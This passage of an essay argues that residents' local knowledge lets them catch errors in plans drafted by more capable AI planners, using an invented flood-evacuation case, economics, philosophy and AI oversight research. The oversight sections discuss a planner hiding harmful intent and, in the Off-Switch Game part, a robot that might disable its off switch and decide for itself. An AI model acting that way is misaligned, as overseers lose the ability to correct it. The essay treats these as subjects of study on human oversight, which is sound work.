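# Local knowledge of affected people as an advantage in reviewing plans

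## Why a less capable reviewer may know what a planner does not

Local knowledge is what people know about particular circumstances because they live or work in them. A resident knows which lane floods first and which neighbour cannot manage stairs. Planners in a ministry or an engineering firm usually lack most of this knowledge. The economist Friedrich Hayek used this point to argue against central planning in the 1940s. AI systems now draft plans too, and the best of them predict many things better than the people whose lives the plans would change. Can those people still usefully check a plan if its maker reasons better than they do?

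A planner is the person, agency or AI system that draws up a plan for others. A reviewer judges the plan before anyone carries it out. An affected party is a person or group whose circumstances the plan would change. A world model is whatever a planner or reviewer uses to predict a plan's effects, such as a computer simulation or a farmer's long experience of a river.

In an invented case, an AI system plans flood defences and evacuation routes for a river district of 200 households. It has elevation maps accurate to a few centimetres, sixty years of rainfall and river-gauge records, the road network and the census, and it simulates the spread of water better than any human hydrologist. It proposes a wall along the east bank, a pumping station, and a route for each household to one of three assembly points. Forty households are to leave by a footbridge behind an old mill. The mill's owner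 locks the gate to that bridge at dusk. Everybody on that side of the river knows about the gate, but no map or database records it.

### Making a plan, judging it and carrying it out

A reviewer can help only if they see the plan before it takes effect. Eric Drexler described a way of organising AI systems that guarantees this, which he called the open agency model. He contrasted it with the older picture of a unitary agent, a single AI system that has goals, forms plans and acts on them, and whose plans may be unreadable to anyone outside it.

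In an open agency, different systems do these jobs. People set a goal, a budget and a time limit. Several generative models (AI that produces text or designs on request) propose plans, most of which are discarded. Other systems critique the rest and help select among them. Still others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, while independent monitoring guides its revision. Drexler had in mind jobs like building a factory or developing a drug, which people already divide up in much this way. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he has humans choose among the plans while AI advisers point out problems. In the flood district, AI systems would propose competing plans, a council would pick one, and contractors would build the wall a stretch at a time.

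All this allows for a human reviewer but gives no reason to want one. Drexler warns that "division of labor does not imply division of competence", and that an arbitrarily capable model could fill any of the roles. If an AI critic finds more flaws than a resident does, the AI should presumably review the plans.

How much a reviewer can convey also matters. One reader commented under *The Open Agency Model* that a person who picks one plan out of four billion conveys only four bytes of information about their preferences, while a plan for an advanced task contains kilobytes. The reader suggested repeated feedback instead of a single selection. The mill gate makes the difficulty worse. Residents could mention it in one spoken sentence, but if they could only rank finished plans, they would have no way to bring it up unless one of the plans happened to avoid the footbridge.

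### The worry about judging a better predictor

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a standard definition by Bowman and colleagues, which concerns supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". The paper also notes that nobody has documented a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production.

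In *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that nobody can read a powerful AI's plan and tell whether its consequences will be good. The AI searches through options that humans never consider, and its outputs take effect through a real world that humans only partly understand. He adds that people could trace every effect of an AI's plan in advance only if the AI were much weaker than they are in that domain, which suggests that people cannot check the plans most worth having. In his example, someone in the thirteenth century who is shown the correct design for an air conditioner still will not see why the air comes out cold, because the design uses laws of physics that nobody then knew.

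Two other papers reach a milder form of the same conclusion. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, separate closed worlds, where a checker largely comes with the task, from open ones, where it does not. A flood plan belongs to the open kind, unlike a mathematical proof. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) focuses on political authority. A diligent citizen can in principle follow a judge's 200-page opinion, because the two have the same kind of mind. Once an AI agent is far enough beyond its overseers, they can no longer evaluate it independently, and its legitimacy and accountability both fail because they depend on that ability.

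I think the worry is right about certifying a plan but overreaches when applied to finding faults in one. To certify a plan, a reviewer has to be satisfied about everything it would cause, and Yudkowsky's argument is hard to answer on that point. But a reviewer can show that a plan is faulty by finding one false assumption. The thirteenth-century householder cannot explain the air conditioner, but may well know that the wall meant to hold it is about to fall down. In the flood district, nobody can check the simulation, but forty households can see that their route ends at a locked gate. Local knowledge like this can help catch the more ordinary failure, in which a well-meaning planner has a fact wrong. It will not expose a planner that hides its intent to do harm, which is the case Yudkowsky fears most.

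### The reviewer as a weaker copy of the planner

Work on AI oversight has paid little attention to this possibility, partly because of how researchers set the problem up. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the common framing as a powerful model that people do not trust and a weaker judge that they do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise defines scalable oversight as research on how less capable systems might oversee more capable ones. Both descriptions rank the reviewer below the planner on a single scale.

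*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models a judge who has to decide between the answers of two AI consultants. Each party's capability is a single number, κ, and its chance of answering correctly on its own is f(κ), where f is the same increasing function for all three. The judge's κ is lower than that of the better consultant, and at κ = 0 the judge does no better than a coin toss between the two answers. The model has no separate term for a judge who scores worse overall but knows something that both consultants lack. This hardly matters on the exam-style benchmarks that Jiang and colleagues use, since the answer to a physics question does not depend on local knowledge. They do discuss unequal information, but the judge is the one who has less of it. In most of the earlier experiments where debate between AI systems helped,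 the judge had no access to the reference material.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI replaced the human supervisor with a small language model. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained the much larger GPT-4 on those imperfect labels. They measured how far GPT-4 closed the gap between the small model's performance and GPT-4's performance when trained on correct answers. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, it typically closed about half the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when they added a training term that favoured confident predictions. The small models had the same general architecture and pretraining data as GPT-4, so the supervisor was a weaker copy of the system it supervised. Burns and colleagues were hopeful because such a supervisor only has to elicit "what the strong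 model already knows", rather than teach it anything new. The planner does not already know about the mill gate, so no method of elicitation will bring it out.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that it matters whether a small model stands in for a person. They had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite sides of questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Human judges improved from 41.3% correct before the debate to 57.6% after it. Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be chance. The comparison is a little uneven because the models started much higher and had less room to gain, but it is still a reason to be cautious about using model judges to draw conclusions about human reviewers. The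 human judges also had no facts of their own to contribute, because Carro and colleagues chose topics the public would not know.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) comes closer, because both sides have private information, meaning a fact that one party has and another lacks, whatever their abilities. The human knows what she wants, and the AI knows how good its proposed action is, perhaps because a robot has inspected a place that its supervisor cannot assess directly. In the flood district, by contrast, the humans have the facts about the gate.

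### Reasoning better and having the facts

One person may judge a plan better than another because they can infer more from the same evidence, or because they have evidence the other lacks. A hydrologist can forecast next week's flood from a gauge record better than a shopkeeper can, but the shopkeeper may have seen water come up through a drain that has no gauge. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) call these differences capability asymmetry and information asymmetry, and identify them as the two main reasons a human and an AI together can do better than either alone.

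More computing power or better training improves a planner's reasoning, but somebody has to go and find out about the gate. A good reasoner can still infer a great deal that nobody has reported. A clever planner might guess that a privately owned mill has a gate, though it would struggle to guess when the owner locks it. The value of a reviewer's facts therefore depends on how much they overlap with the information the planner already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) formalizes this relationship.

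### The user of the house and the wearer of the shoe

The idea that a user may judge better than a maker is very old. In the third book of the *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether ordinary citizens should elect officials and call them to account. The obvious objection is that only a physician can judge a physician, and only people who know geometry can choose a geometer well. Aristotle replies that in some arts the maker is not the only judge, or the best one. The master of a house judges it better than its builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook. (The pilot is an odd companion for the guest, since steering is itself a skill.)

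Aristotle also argues in the same chapter that the many judge music and poetry better than a single man, because some understand one part and some another, and together they understand the whole. This is an early case for what we would now call distributed review, in which many people each check the part of a plan that affects them. Aristotle doubted that the argument held for every group of people.

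The American philosopher John Dewey wrote in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that the man who wears the shoe "knows best that it pinches and where it ...". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* describes the book as a defence of participatory democracy against sceptics such as Walter Lippmann. Dewey argued that experts who become a class apart lose touch with the needs they should serve. He also remarked that "no innate faculty of mind can make up for the absence of facts". He was excusing the public, which he thought judged badly because it lacked data, but the remark applies just as well to a brilliant planner who lacks the facts.

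Neither Dewey nor Aristotle hands the work itself over to the user. Dewey thought the shoemaker was the best judge of how to mend the shoe, and Aristotle approved of laws that let the many elect officials and call them to account, but not hold office individually. Similarly, a resident can report the locked gate without knowing where the forty households should go instead.

Their examples are weaker support for reviewing plans, though, because the guest has already eaten the dinner and the wearer has already felt the shoe pinch. A reviewer has to spot the problem on paper, before anyone has built the wall or walked the route, which is much harder.

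Aristotle and Dewey were also arguing about who should hold power, which is a separate matter. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) says that an AI agent does not gain the right to make a choice just because it foresees the results more accurately than the engineers do. Residents might have a decision right, meaning the authority to make a choice and not just comment on it, even if they knew nothing useful. The argument here is only about what they know.

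### The argument in five premises

1. **Some plans fail because of particular facts.** The evacuation fails at the gate even if the planner's general account of rivers and traffic is perfect. The section on local knowledge defines such facts, and the cases in which local people corrected experts test whether they really sink plans.
2. **Affected parties hold such facts and the planner does not.** Experiments that compare local judgement with central data test this, and a later section asks whether an AI planner could gather the facts for itself.
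3. **They can see from the plan that it conflicts with what they know.** If the plan reaches them as a table of coordinates, with the footbridge as "node 41", they will probably miss it. The section on how people are brought to check plans takes this up.
4. **They say so truthfully, and someone who can change the plan listens.** The mill's owner may prefer to keep quiet about the gate, and a neighbour whose view the wall would spoil may invent a drainage problem. The section on mistaken and self-interested objections examines both halves of this premise.
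5. **The errors they catch outweigh the false alarms.** A false alarm is an objection to a part of the plan that is in fact sound. Thirty objections with three good ones among them may be a bargain if one of the three is the gate and the others take an hour each to dismiss. It is a bad bargain if the council gives in to all thirty. The same section on objections tests this, and the conclusion weighs the result.

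The share of a plan's errors that review catches is the product of the rates at which the first four premises hold. Suppose that particular facts cause half of the errors, that some resident knows the relevant fact in 80% of those cases, that the resident notices the conflict half the time, and that half of the conflicts noticed lead to an objection that gets a hearing. Review then catches 10% of errors (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5). These numbers are made up, but with them, finding residents who knew every relevant fact would raise the share caught only to 12.5%, while making the plan clear enough that nobody missed a conflict would raise it to 20%.

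## What counts as local knowledge

A resident can report the locked mill gate in one sentence, and anyone can check it by walking down to the bridge after dusk. Much of what people know about where they live is harder to pass on. A boatman may sense that a landing place is bad without being able to explain why, and a farmer may not know whether he will leave his cattle until the water rises. All of this is called local knowledge, but some of it is much more useful to a reviewer than the rest.

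### Hayek's argument against the central planner

The standard account comes from Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), written during a dispute over whether a socialist state could run an economy without market prices. Hayek argues that nobody ever has all the relevant information, because it exists only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces in the heads of separate people. If a single mind did have it all, including everybody's preferences and the means available, finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic.

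Hayek then distinguishes two kinds of knowledge. Scientific knowledge consists of general rules, and he is willing to assume that a well-chosen body of experts could have the best of it. The other kind is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples are mostly commercial: knowing about an idle machine, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supplies, or the half-empty journeys of tramp steamers, from which a shipper makes a living. Practically everybody has some advantage of this sort over everybody else, and it has little to do with cleverness.

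Goods keep arriving because people make small adjustments every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver. In Hayek's view, advocates of planning overlook these adjustments and imagine that once a factory is running, the rest is more or less mechanical. Even if a planner somehow gathered every fact, the information would be out of date within days.

Statistics hide all this, because totals change much less than the details beneath them. To produce a total, a statistician also has to lump together things that differ in location, quality and other respects, and the decision may depend on those differences. In the flood district, the census might show 120 cars among 200 households, which looks like enough to move everybody, but that total doesn't show where the cars are during the day. If seventy of them are parked at a railway station across the valley every weekday,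 only fifty will be in the district during a weekday daytime flood.

Hayek concludes that a central planner must find some way to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot". But this man knows little beyond his immediate surroundings. Hayek's solution is the price system. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal.

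Hayek's point about statistics supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. Adding things up destroys detail, but a list with a separate line for each car, showing where it is hour by hour, would keep that detail. The obstacle is the labour of compiling the list and keeping it current. A later section considers whether AI removes that obstacle.

### The cost of moving a fact

Hayek takes it as given that knowledge is scattered and never considers how hard it is to transfer. Jensen and Meckling's *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992) bases its account on that difficulty. It calls knowledge specific if it is hard to transfer from one person to another and general if it is easy, with a continuous scale in between. Prices and quantities are general. A transfer counts only if the recipient understands the message well enough to act on it, so buying a physics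 textbook does not transfer the physics. By this measure much scientific knowledge is specific too, so this division differs from Hayek's. An organisation can either transfer the knowledge to whoever has the right to decide or give that right to whoever has the knowledge.

Local knowledge can be hard to pass on even when each fact, like the one about the mill gate, takes only a sentence to state. Jensen and Meckling point out that after a failure, people can often see that somebody could easily have passed on the crucial fact. Beforehand, nobody knew it would be crucial, so the relevant effort is that of passing on a much larger body of facts, most of them useless. Suppose each of the 200 households could state 500 facts about its house, habits and neighbours. At ten seconds each, listening to them would take about 280 hours, and the gate would be one item among 100,000.

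Reviewing a draft avoids much of this difficulty, though Jensen and Meckling do not discuss it. A resident asked to name anything that might matter in a flood may never mention the gate, but she probably will if a council official shows her a route that crosses the footbridge at night. The planner sends each household the few lines of the plan that concern it, and the household has to report only the conflicts.

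### Facts that matter only in combination

Software companies have a similar problem. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) gives the example of a developer who knows that a caching layer, a temporary store that speeds up a system, keeps users' data for 72 hours after a deletion request. Other people in the company know who those users are and what privacy rules apply to them. The privacy problem becomes visible only when someone combines these facts. Telling developers to report anything with ethical implications does not help much, because a developer would need to know about the users and the rules to see that there was something to report. Nothing like a price reveals the problem either, since a breach of privacy costs the company nothing until the harm is done.

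Gogoll puts this into a simple model. Every decision has a set R of ethically relevant relations, each of which pairs a fact about how the system works with a fact about how people will use it. A relation is visible if at least one person has both facts. People recognise only some of the visible relations, and only some of those they recognise get enough of a hearing to affect the decision. If U is the set that gets through, the gap is

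G = 1 − |U| / |R|.

In Gogoll's worked example, six of ten relations are visible, three are recognised and one affects the decision, so the gap is 0.9. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper is a conceptual argument with no measurements of its own.

Gogoll claims that closing only one of the three leaks brings no net improvement, but in the example it brings a modest one. If all ten relations became visible, and people still recognised half of them and acted on a third of those they recognised, about 1.7 relations would reach the decision instead of one. The gap would fall from 0.9 to 0.83.

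Showing residents a draft plan lets them combine the planner's knowledge with their own. Residents of the flood district should also find problems easier to recognise than developers in a software firm do. Gogoll's developers miss the privacy problem because they have learned to think of caching as a trade-off between storage and speed, whereas nobody needs a new vocabulary to see that a locked gate blocks a route. But residents may be ignored just as often as developers are. Gogoll describes how organisations discount what people say outside their recognised field, and this may also happen to a shopkeeper who talks about drainage.

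### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

People could state the kinds of knowledge described so far if prompted, but the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was interested in knowledge they could not state. *The Tacit Dimension* starts from his observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His usual example is cycling. *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) gives the rule that keeps a bicycle upright: to correct a lean of angle a at speed v, steer into a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/a. Learning the formula does not teach anybody to ride. Polanyi explains this by arguing that a skilled person attends to the whole performance and relies on many small movements without attending to them. A pianist who starts concentrating on his fingers can become unable to play.

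Recognising things works in a similar way. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, describes a British police file of 550 facial features from which a witness could assemble a likeness, but even this likeness gave the police only one clue among others. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognised him only in a film that showed him walking. In an experiment Polanyi cites, the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but misidentified the syllables when asked which they were.

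This is fairly encouraging for review, because the subjects could have given a correct warning even though their reason for it would have been false. Fuchs's case suggests that the form of the plan matters too. A boatman who sees nothing wrong with a landing place on a map might object as soon as he stood on it.

Polanyi also claims that all knowledge is either tacit or rooted in tacit knowledge. Even if that is true, it does not distinguish residents from experts, since a hydrologist also learned to read a river gauge by practice. Preston (2022) argues that Polanyi was wrong to find one common pattern in all his cases, and the differences between them are important for a reviewer. Recognition produces a judgement that a person can report, which the skill of riding a bicycle does not.

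The political scientist James C. Scott, in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), revived the Greek word *metis* for the practical skill people gain from long experience in a particular setting. For example, a captain who can cross an ocean still hands the ship over to a local pilot at the harbour mouth. Some metis can be put into a simple rule, such as the advice Scott retells from Native Americans to settlers in New England, to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. Oak leaves grow later when spring is late, so the rule accounts for the weather that year, unlike a fixed date in an almanac.

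### Five kinds, tried on the flood plan

Local knowledge matters to a reviewer if they can turn it into an objection. It can be sorted into five kinds on that basis.

Some local knowledge consists of facts that are on record somewhere the planner has not looked. Suppose the site of a pumping station was a rubbish tip until 1971, and the parish council's minutes mention it. A resident who remembers the tip can object in a sentence and point to the minutes, and the planner can confirm it in an afternoon. The resident loses this advantage if the planner reads the minutes first.

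Some local knowledge consists of unrecorded facts that are easy to state, such as those about the mill gate or a neighbour who cannot manage stairs. These facts suit review best because they lead to short, specific objections that somebody can go and check.

**Tacit skill.** The plan stations two rescue boats at the lower landing. A boatman with thirty years on the river says it is the wrong place, but gives the hydrologist a bad reason. If Polanyi is right that people can know more than they can tell, the bad reason is only weak evidence against the warning, though it is hardly evidence for it. The planner could check how the boatman's earlier warnings turned out, or try launching a boat there in high water. The boatman also knows how to bring a boat alongside in a strong current, but he can't pass on that skill by commenting on the plan, so the district can benefit from it only if he works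 on the boats.

**Preferences and intentions.** Affected people know what they want and what they plan to do. The farmer means to stay with his forty cows, and a woman on the east bank will cross the river to fetch her mother first. Hayek had such things in mind too when he wrote of ends "whose relative importance only these individuals know". People can state their intentions, and planners who ignore them when drawing up an evacuation timetable will get the traffic wrong. But nobody else can verify an intention, and the farmer may be mistaken about what he will do at three in the morning with water in the yard. A planner may also have every fact about the water right and still choose the wrong plan for residents, if they would rather accept a flood every fifty years than have a wall cut them off from the river.

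**Some facts don't exist until people act or see the plan.** Nobody can report today whether the mill's owner will be at home on the night of the flood. The plan itself creates other facts. Once households learn that only one of the three assembly points has heating, many of them will go to that one and overfill it. A reviewer can try to predict this, but perhaps no better than the planner can. A second round of review would pick up some of these reactions, because by then people will have read the plan and will know what they intend to do, but no review can establish what will happen on the night itself.

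Hayek's favourite examples are more like the owner's whereabouts than the gate. Knowing about a half-empty steamer is useful for only a few days, and he describes such knowledge as belonging to "the fleeting moment". Anyone who cites him to support consulting residents is therefore relying on an argument whose strongest examples are the ones that consultation handles worst.

### Commenting on a plan and deciding it

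Hayek thought the ultimate decisions had to rest with the people who know the circumstances, not with a central planner who listens more carefully. But he also says that society can use a person's unique information only if the decisions are left to that person "or are made with his active coöperation". Reviewing a plan is a limited form of cooperation, so some of his argument applies to it.

The claim that knowledge is scattered applies fully to reviewing plans, since it concerns where the facts are and not who decides. The complaint about statistics also applies, because a resident who objects supplies the detail that a total left out. The argument from speed mostly does not apply. A resident who may choose her own way out can turn back when she finds the gate shut, while one who could only comment on the plan last spring has already given her comments. Reviewers also have to persuade somebody.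 A person with the right to decide can act on a hunch, but a reviewer's hunch may have no effect unless she can explain it.

Reviewers also have weaker incentives than owners in a market. Jensen and Meckling point out that an owner who can sell a right and keep the proceeds gains by using knowledge well and loses by using it badly. A reviewer who exaggerates or does not bother to turn up bears no such loss.

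Review does, however, have one advantage over Hayek's remedy, because the planner still coordinates people's decisions while residents correct the facts. Hayek's man on the spot relies on prices for information about the rest of the world, and in a flood there are no useful prices. A householder cannot tell how her choice of road will affect the queue at the bridge, and a farmer cannot tell how much water a higher bank on his field will push onto the next farm. If 200 households each decided for themselves, most of them might take the same road.

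Residents can also have a role between commenting and deciding. Jensen and Meckling, following earlier work by Fama and Jensen, separate the right to initiate and implement a proposal from the right to ratify it and monitor what follows. They argue that when people low in an organisation have the knowledge needed for ratifying and monitoring, they should hold some of those rights. Residents who can only comment on the footbridge route depend on someone being willing to listen, but with a right to ratify they could refuse the route until somebody dealt with the gate.

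In Jensen and Meckling's analysis, moving a decision down towards the people with the relevant knowledge reduces the losses from poor information but increases the losses from conflicting aims. The best level for the decision is where moving it one step further down would add as much to the losses from conflicting aims as it would take off the losses from poor information. Forty households with a veto over the evacuation route might use it to fix the gate or to get a new bus shelter.

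How much power residents need therefore depends on what they know. A comment about the gate works nearly as well as a veto if the planner pays attention. But residents must have the authority to act on the spot if they are to use the boatman's skill in handling a boat, or respond to a route that turns out to be blocked on the night. A sensible flood plan would invite objections beforehand and also leave its wardens some discretion during the flood.

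### Whether being affected makes anyone an expert

The people a plan affects are not always the people who know about the place. Sociologists of science had shown that people without scientific qualifications sometimes know things that scientists need. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) accepts this and considers how far to extend the group of contributors, and on what grounds. It argues that people become experts through relevant experience, and that having a stake gives them political rights but does not make them experts.

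They illustrate this with the sheep farmers of Cumbria in north-west England, who in some respects knew more than government scientists about sheep on contaminated land (see a later section). If a group of London financiers had bought the farms just before the contamination and kept the farmers on as managers, much of the stake would have passed to the financiers, but the farmers would have kept all of their expertise. A stake also differs from expertise in that a solicitor can represent it on the holder's behalf.

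Collins and Evans also hold that experience alone does not make someone an expert. They do not count even enormous experience of lying in bed in the morning as expertise, because anyone could master it immediately.

They accept that residents have real expertise in local planning, but they call it partial. People who live beside a proposed quarry know exactly how it would damage the place and may know nothing of its effects on the wider region. This biases their knowledge against the quarry, even without self-interest. Self-interest can even favour the quarry, since a labourer may fully understand the damage and still want the job.

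A review open only to affected people would therefore leave out the postman, who knows the gate well but lives ten miles away. It would include a family that moved to the flood district last month, because they are as affected as anybody, even though they have never heard of the gate.

Knowing about the gate, however, fails the test of lying in bed, because anybody could learn it in one evening, yet it could still save forty households. Collins and Evans were asking who should contribute to a technical judgement as an expert, and a witness does not need to be an expert. Their standard suits the boatman's verdict on the landing place, because the planner has to rely on the boatman's judgement, but it is too strict for facts that somebody can go and check.

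They also point out that for two groups to combine their knowledge, only one has to learn enough of the other's subject to follow the conversation. Residents don't need to learn hydrology if the planner, or a go-between, can understand what the residents are talking about.

Collins and Evans later described their target as the idea, then dominant in the field, that giving ordinary citizens more rights and scientific experts less influence would solve the problems of science in policy. Critics replied that they had misunderstood the purpose of participation. Jasanoff (2003) argued in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* that the public can contest how experts frame a question as well as supply missing expertise. Brian Wynne, whose study of the sheep farmers Collins and Evans had relied on, made a similar objection. Residents of the flood district, for example, might ask why the town upstream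 can keep paving its fields, and they need no special experience of the river to ask this. The critics' argument is a good reason to let people speak, but it is relevant to their advantage in knowledge only where the framing hides a factual assumption, such as that the water will come over the bank and not up through the drains.

Standpoint theory, which feminist thinkers such as Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed from the 1980s, holds that people subject to an arrangement can learn things about it that the people in charge overlook, because they are the ones who have to cope when it fails. Patricia Hill Collins gave the example of Black women who worked as servants in white American households and saw their employers' lives at close range while remaining outsiders. Most standpoint theorists add that people do not gain this insight automatically from their social position, but have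 to work it out, usually together, by reflecting on what has happened to them.

Standpoint theorists therefore disagree with Collins and Evans less than it first appears, since both require experience. Collins and Evans look mainly for practice in some specialism, while standpoint theorists also count the experience of living with other people's decisions. For example, a wheelchair user who spent the last evacuation at the foot of the school steps knows of a problem with that assembly point that even her longtime neighbours had no reason to notice.

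She learned it from something that had already happened, as Dewey's wearer of the shoe did. In a district that has been evacuated several times but has never had a wall, residents are likely to be much better judges of the routes than of the wall.

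## Missing information and weaker reasoning compared

Estimating the value of a fact helps us compare a resident's knowledge of the mill gate with a planner's better reasoning. A fact's value is how much a decision improves, on average, when whoever makes it learns the fact first.

### The price of one fact

Suppose the planner proposes sending the forty households over the footbridge. If the bridge is open, the plan gains 1 unit compared with doing nothing. If it is shut, the plan loses 2, because people reach a dead end with the water behind them. Based on all its records, the planner estimates a 0.7 chance that the bridge is open. The plan gains 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1 on average, so a planner with nobody to ask should go ahead.

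A resident who knows whether the bridge is open would approve the plan if it is and stop it if it isn't. Letting her decide yields 0.7 on average, so her knowledge adds 0.6, six times the plan's value without it.

Real residents make mistakes. If the reviewer is wrong with probability *e*, regardless of which answer is correct, deferring to her yields 0.7(1 − *e*) − 0.6*e*, which is 0.7 − 1.3*e*. This is more than 0.1 as long as *e* is below about 46%, so deferring to her is worthwhile even if she is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

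Now suppose the planner obtains a register of private gates, and the chance that the bridge is open rises to 0.95. Acting alone then yields 0.85, and deferring yields 0.95 − 1.05*e*. Deferring is better only if the reviewer is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time. The table gives the same calculation for other starting probabilities, with the gain and the loss unchanged.

| Chance that the plan is sound | Planner decides alone | Fully informed reviewer decides | Deferring pays if the reviewer errs less than |
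|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 (it drops the plan) | 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 46% |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2% |

A reviewer can make the most mistakes and still help when the planner is close to undecided. When the planner is justifiably 99% sure, few people know anything reliably enough to overrule it. False alarms cause most of the harm when the planner's confidence is high. If the planner is justifiably 95% sure, a reviewer who catches every bad plan but also stops 12% of the sound ones lowers the average from 0.85 to about 0.84.

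These thresholds apply to a reviewer whose word is final. A planner can also treat an objection as evidence, and the reviewer can then be much less reliable and still be useful. Suppose the planner is at 0.95 and a resident errs 20% of the time, which is far too often for her to have a veto. When she objects, the chance that the bridge is shut rises from 5% to about 17%. Going ahead is still the better choice, but it would be worth giving up as much as 0.35 units to find out for certain first, and walking to the bridge after dusk would take far less than that.

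### Better data and better reasoning

The planner's estimate rose from 0.7 to 0.95 because it obtained a new register. If it had instead become much better at reasoning but kept the same records, its estimate would have stayed at 0.7, provided that was already the best estimate those records could support. Among a hundred districts with identical records, seventy would have an open bridge and thirty a locked one, and even a perfect reasoner could not tell from the records which were which. The planner would still earn 0.1 per plan, and a resident's fact would still be worth 0.6.

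Better data therefore reduce the reviewer's advantage. Better reasoning about the same data does not if the planner has already drawn everything it can from them, but that is a big assumption. The planner's files might include mobile phone movements, and a better planner might notice from these that in some districts nobody crosses the bridge after dark. Suppose this lets it sort the hundred districts into sixty where the bridge is open with probability 0.95 and forty where the probability is only 0.325. It goes ahead in the sixty, drops the plan in the forty, and averages 0.51 over all hundred. The resident's fact is now worth 0.19 instead of 0.6, even though the planner has no new data.

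How far better reasoning can make up for missing information depends on whether the missing fact leaves traces. A planner can infer that a gate is locked from people's movements, but a farmer's intention to stay with his cows may leave no trace until the night he acts on it. Anyone who expects more intelligent planners to make local reviewers redundant has to show that the relevant facts leave traces, or that the planner will collect the ones that don't.

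### When a machine should wait for a person

The same arithmetic appears in research on whether an AI system would let people switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot considering one action, whose value to a human, U, may be positive or negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce the action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the off switch. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is.

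If she always makes the choice that is better for her, the robot never loses by waiting. Its gain from waiting, compared with the better of its other two options, is

Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

Δ is the smaller of the robot's expected gain from cases where the action is good and its expected loss from cases where the action is bad. For the footbridge these are 0.7 and 0.6, so Δ, the value of the resident's fact, is 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out the parallel with a standard theorem that free information never has a negative expected value.

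The paper is mainly about a robot that is unsure what people want, but a footnote covers missing facts too. A robot that knew the human's wishes perfectly might still lack "some key datum" that she has, and so choose an action she knows would be disastrous. The formula also applies here, since it requires only that she can tell whether U is positive and the robot can't.

Human error weakens the case for waiting. The paper models a person who errs mostly when little is at stake, allowing the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). At β = 0 she is always right, and as β grows her choice approaches a coin toss. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

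Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C),

where π′ is the rate at which she becomes more likely to allow the action as its value rises, and P(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's own best guess. The robot's uncertainty therefore counts in favour of waiting. Its confidence counts against waiting, and all the more if she overrides it often. The extreme case in the paper is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.

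For the footbridge, a reviewer with β = 1 would stop 27% of sound plans and let through 12% of bad ones. If the planner is initially 70% confident that the plan is sound, deferring to the reviewer has an expected value of 0.44, far better than the 0.1 from proceeding without review. If the planner is initially 95% confident, deferring yields 0.68, which is worse than the 0.85 without it.

A resident who fails to recognise the footbridge in a list of grid references will miss it however many lives depend on it, so a model in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise is too favourable to the reviewer. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) instead allows for any pattern of human error and any belief on the robot's part, and shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates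 her preferences and the robot learns from them. The robot again never disables the switch if she is fully rational. If she is not, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

A planner's confidence therefore has to be justified. Suppose the records support only a 0.7 probability that a plan is good, but the planner believes 0.95. It will overrule a resident who errs 10% of the time and gain an average of 0.1 per plan, instead of the 0.57 it would gain by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues similarly caution designers that an overconfident system is hard to correct. An underconfident system is ineffective because it cannot identify which of its possible actions is worth proposing, and the loss is greater when it has many to choose from.

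"The Off-Switch Game" notes that its model is limited because the human is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. In the flood district, a planner that could send a drone to look at the gate would have less reason to wait for the residents.

### When both sides know something

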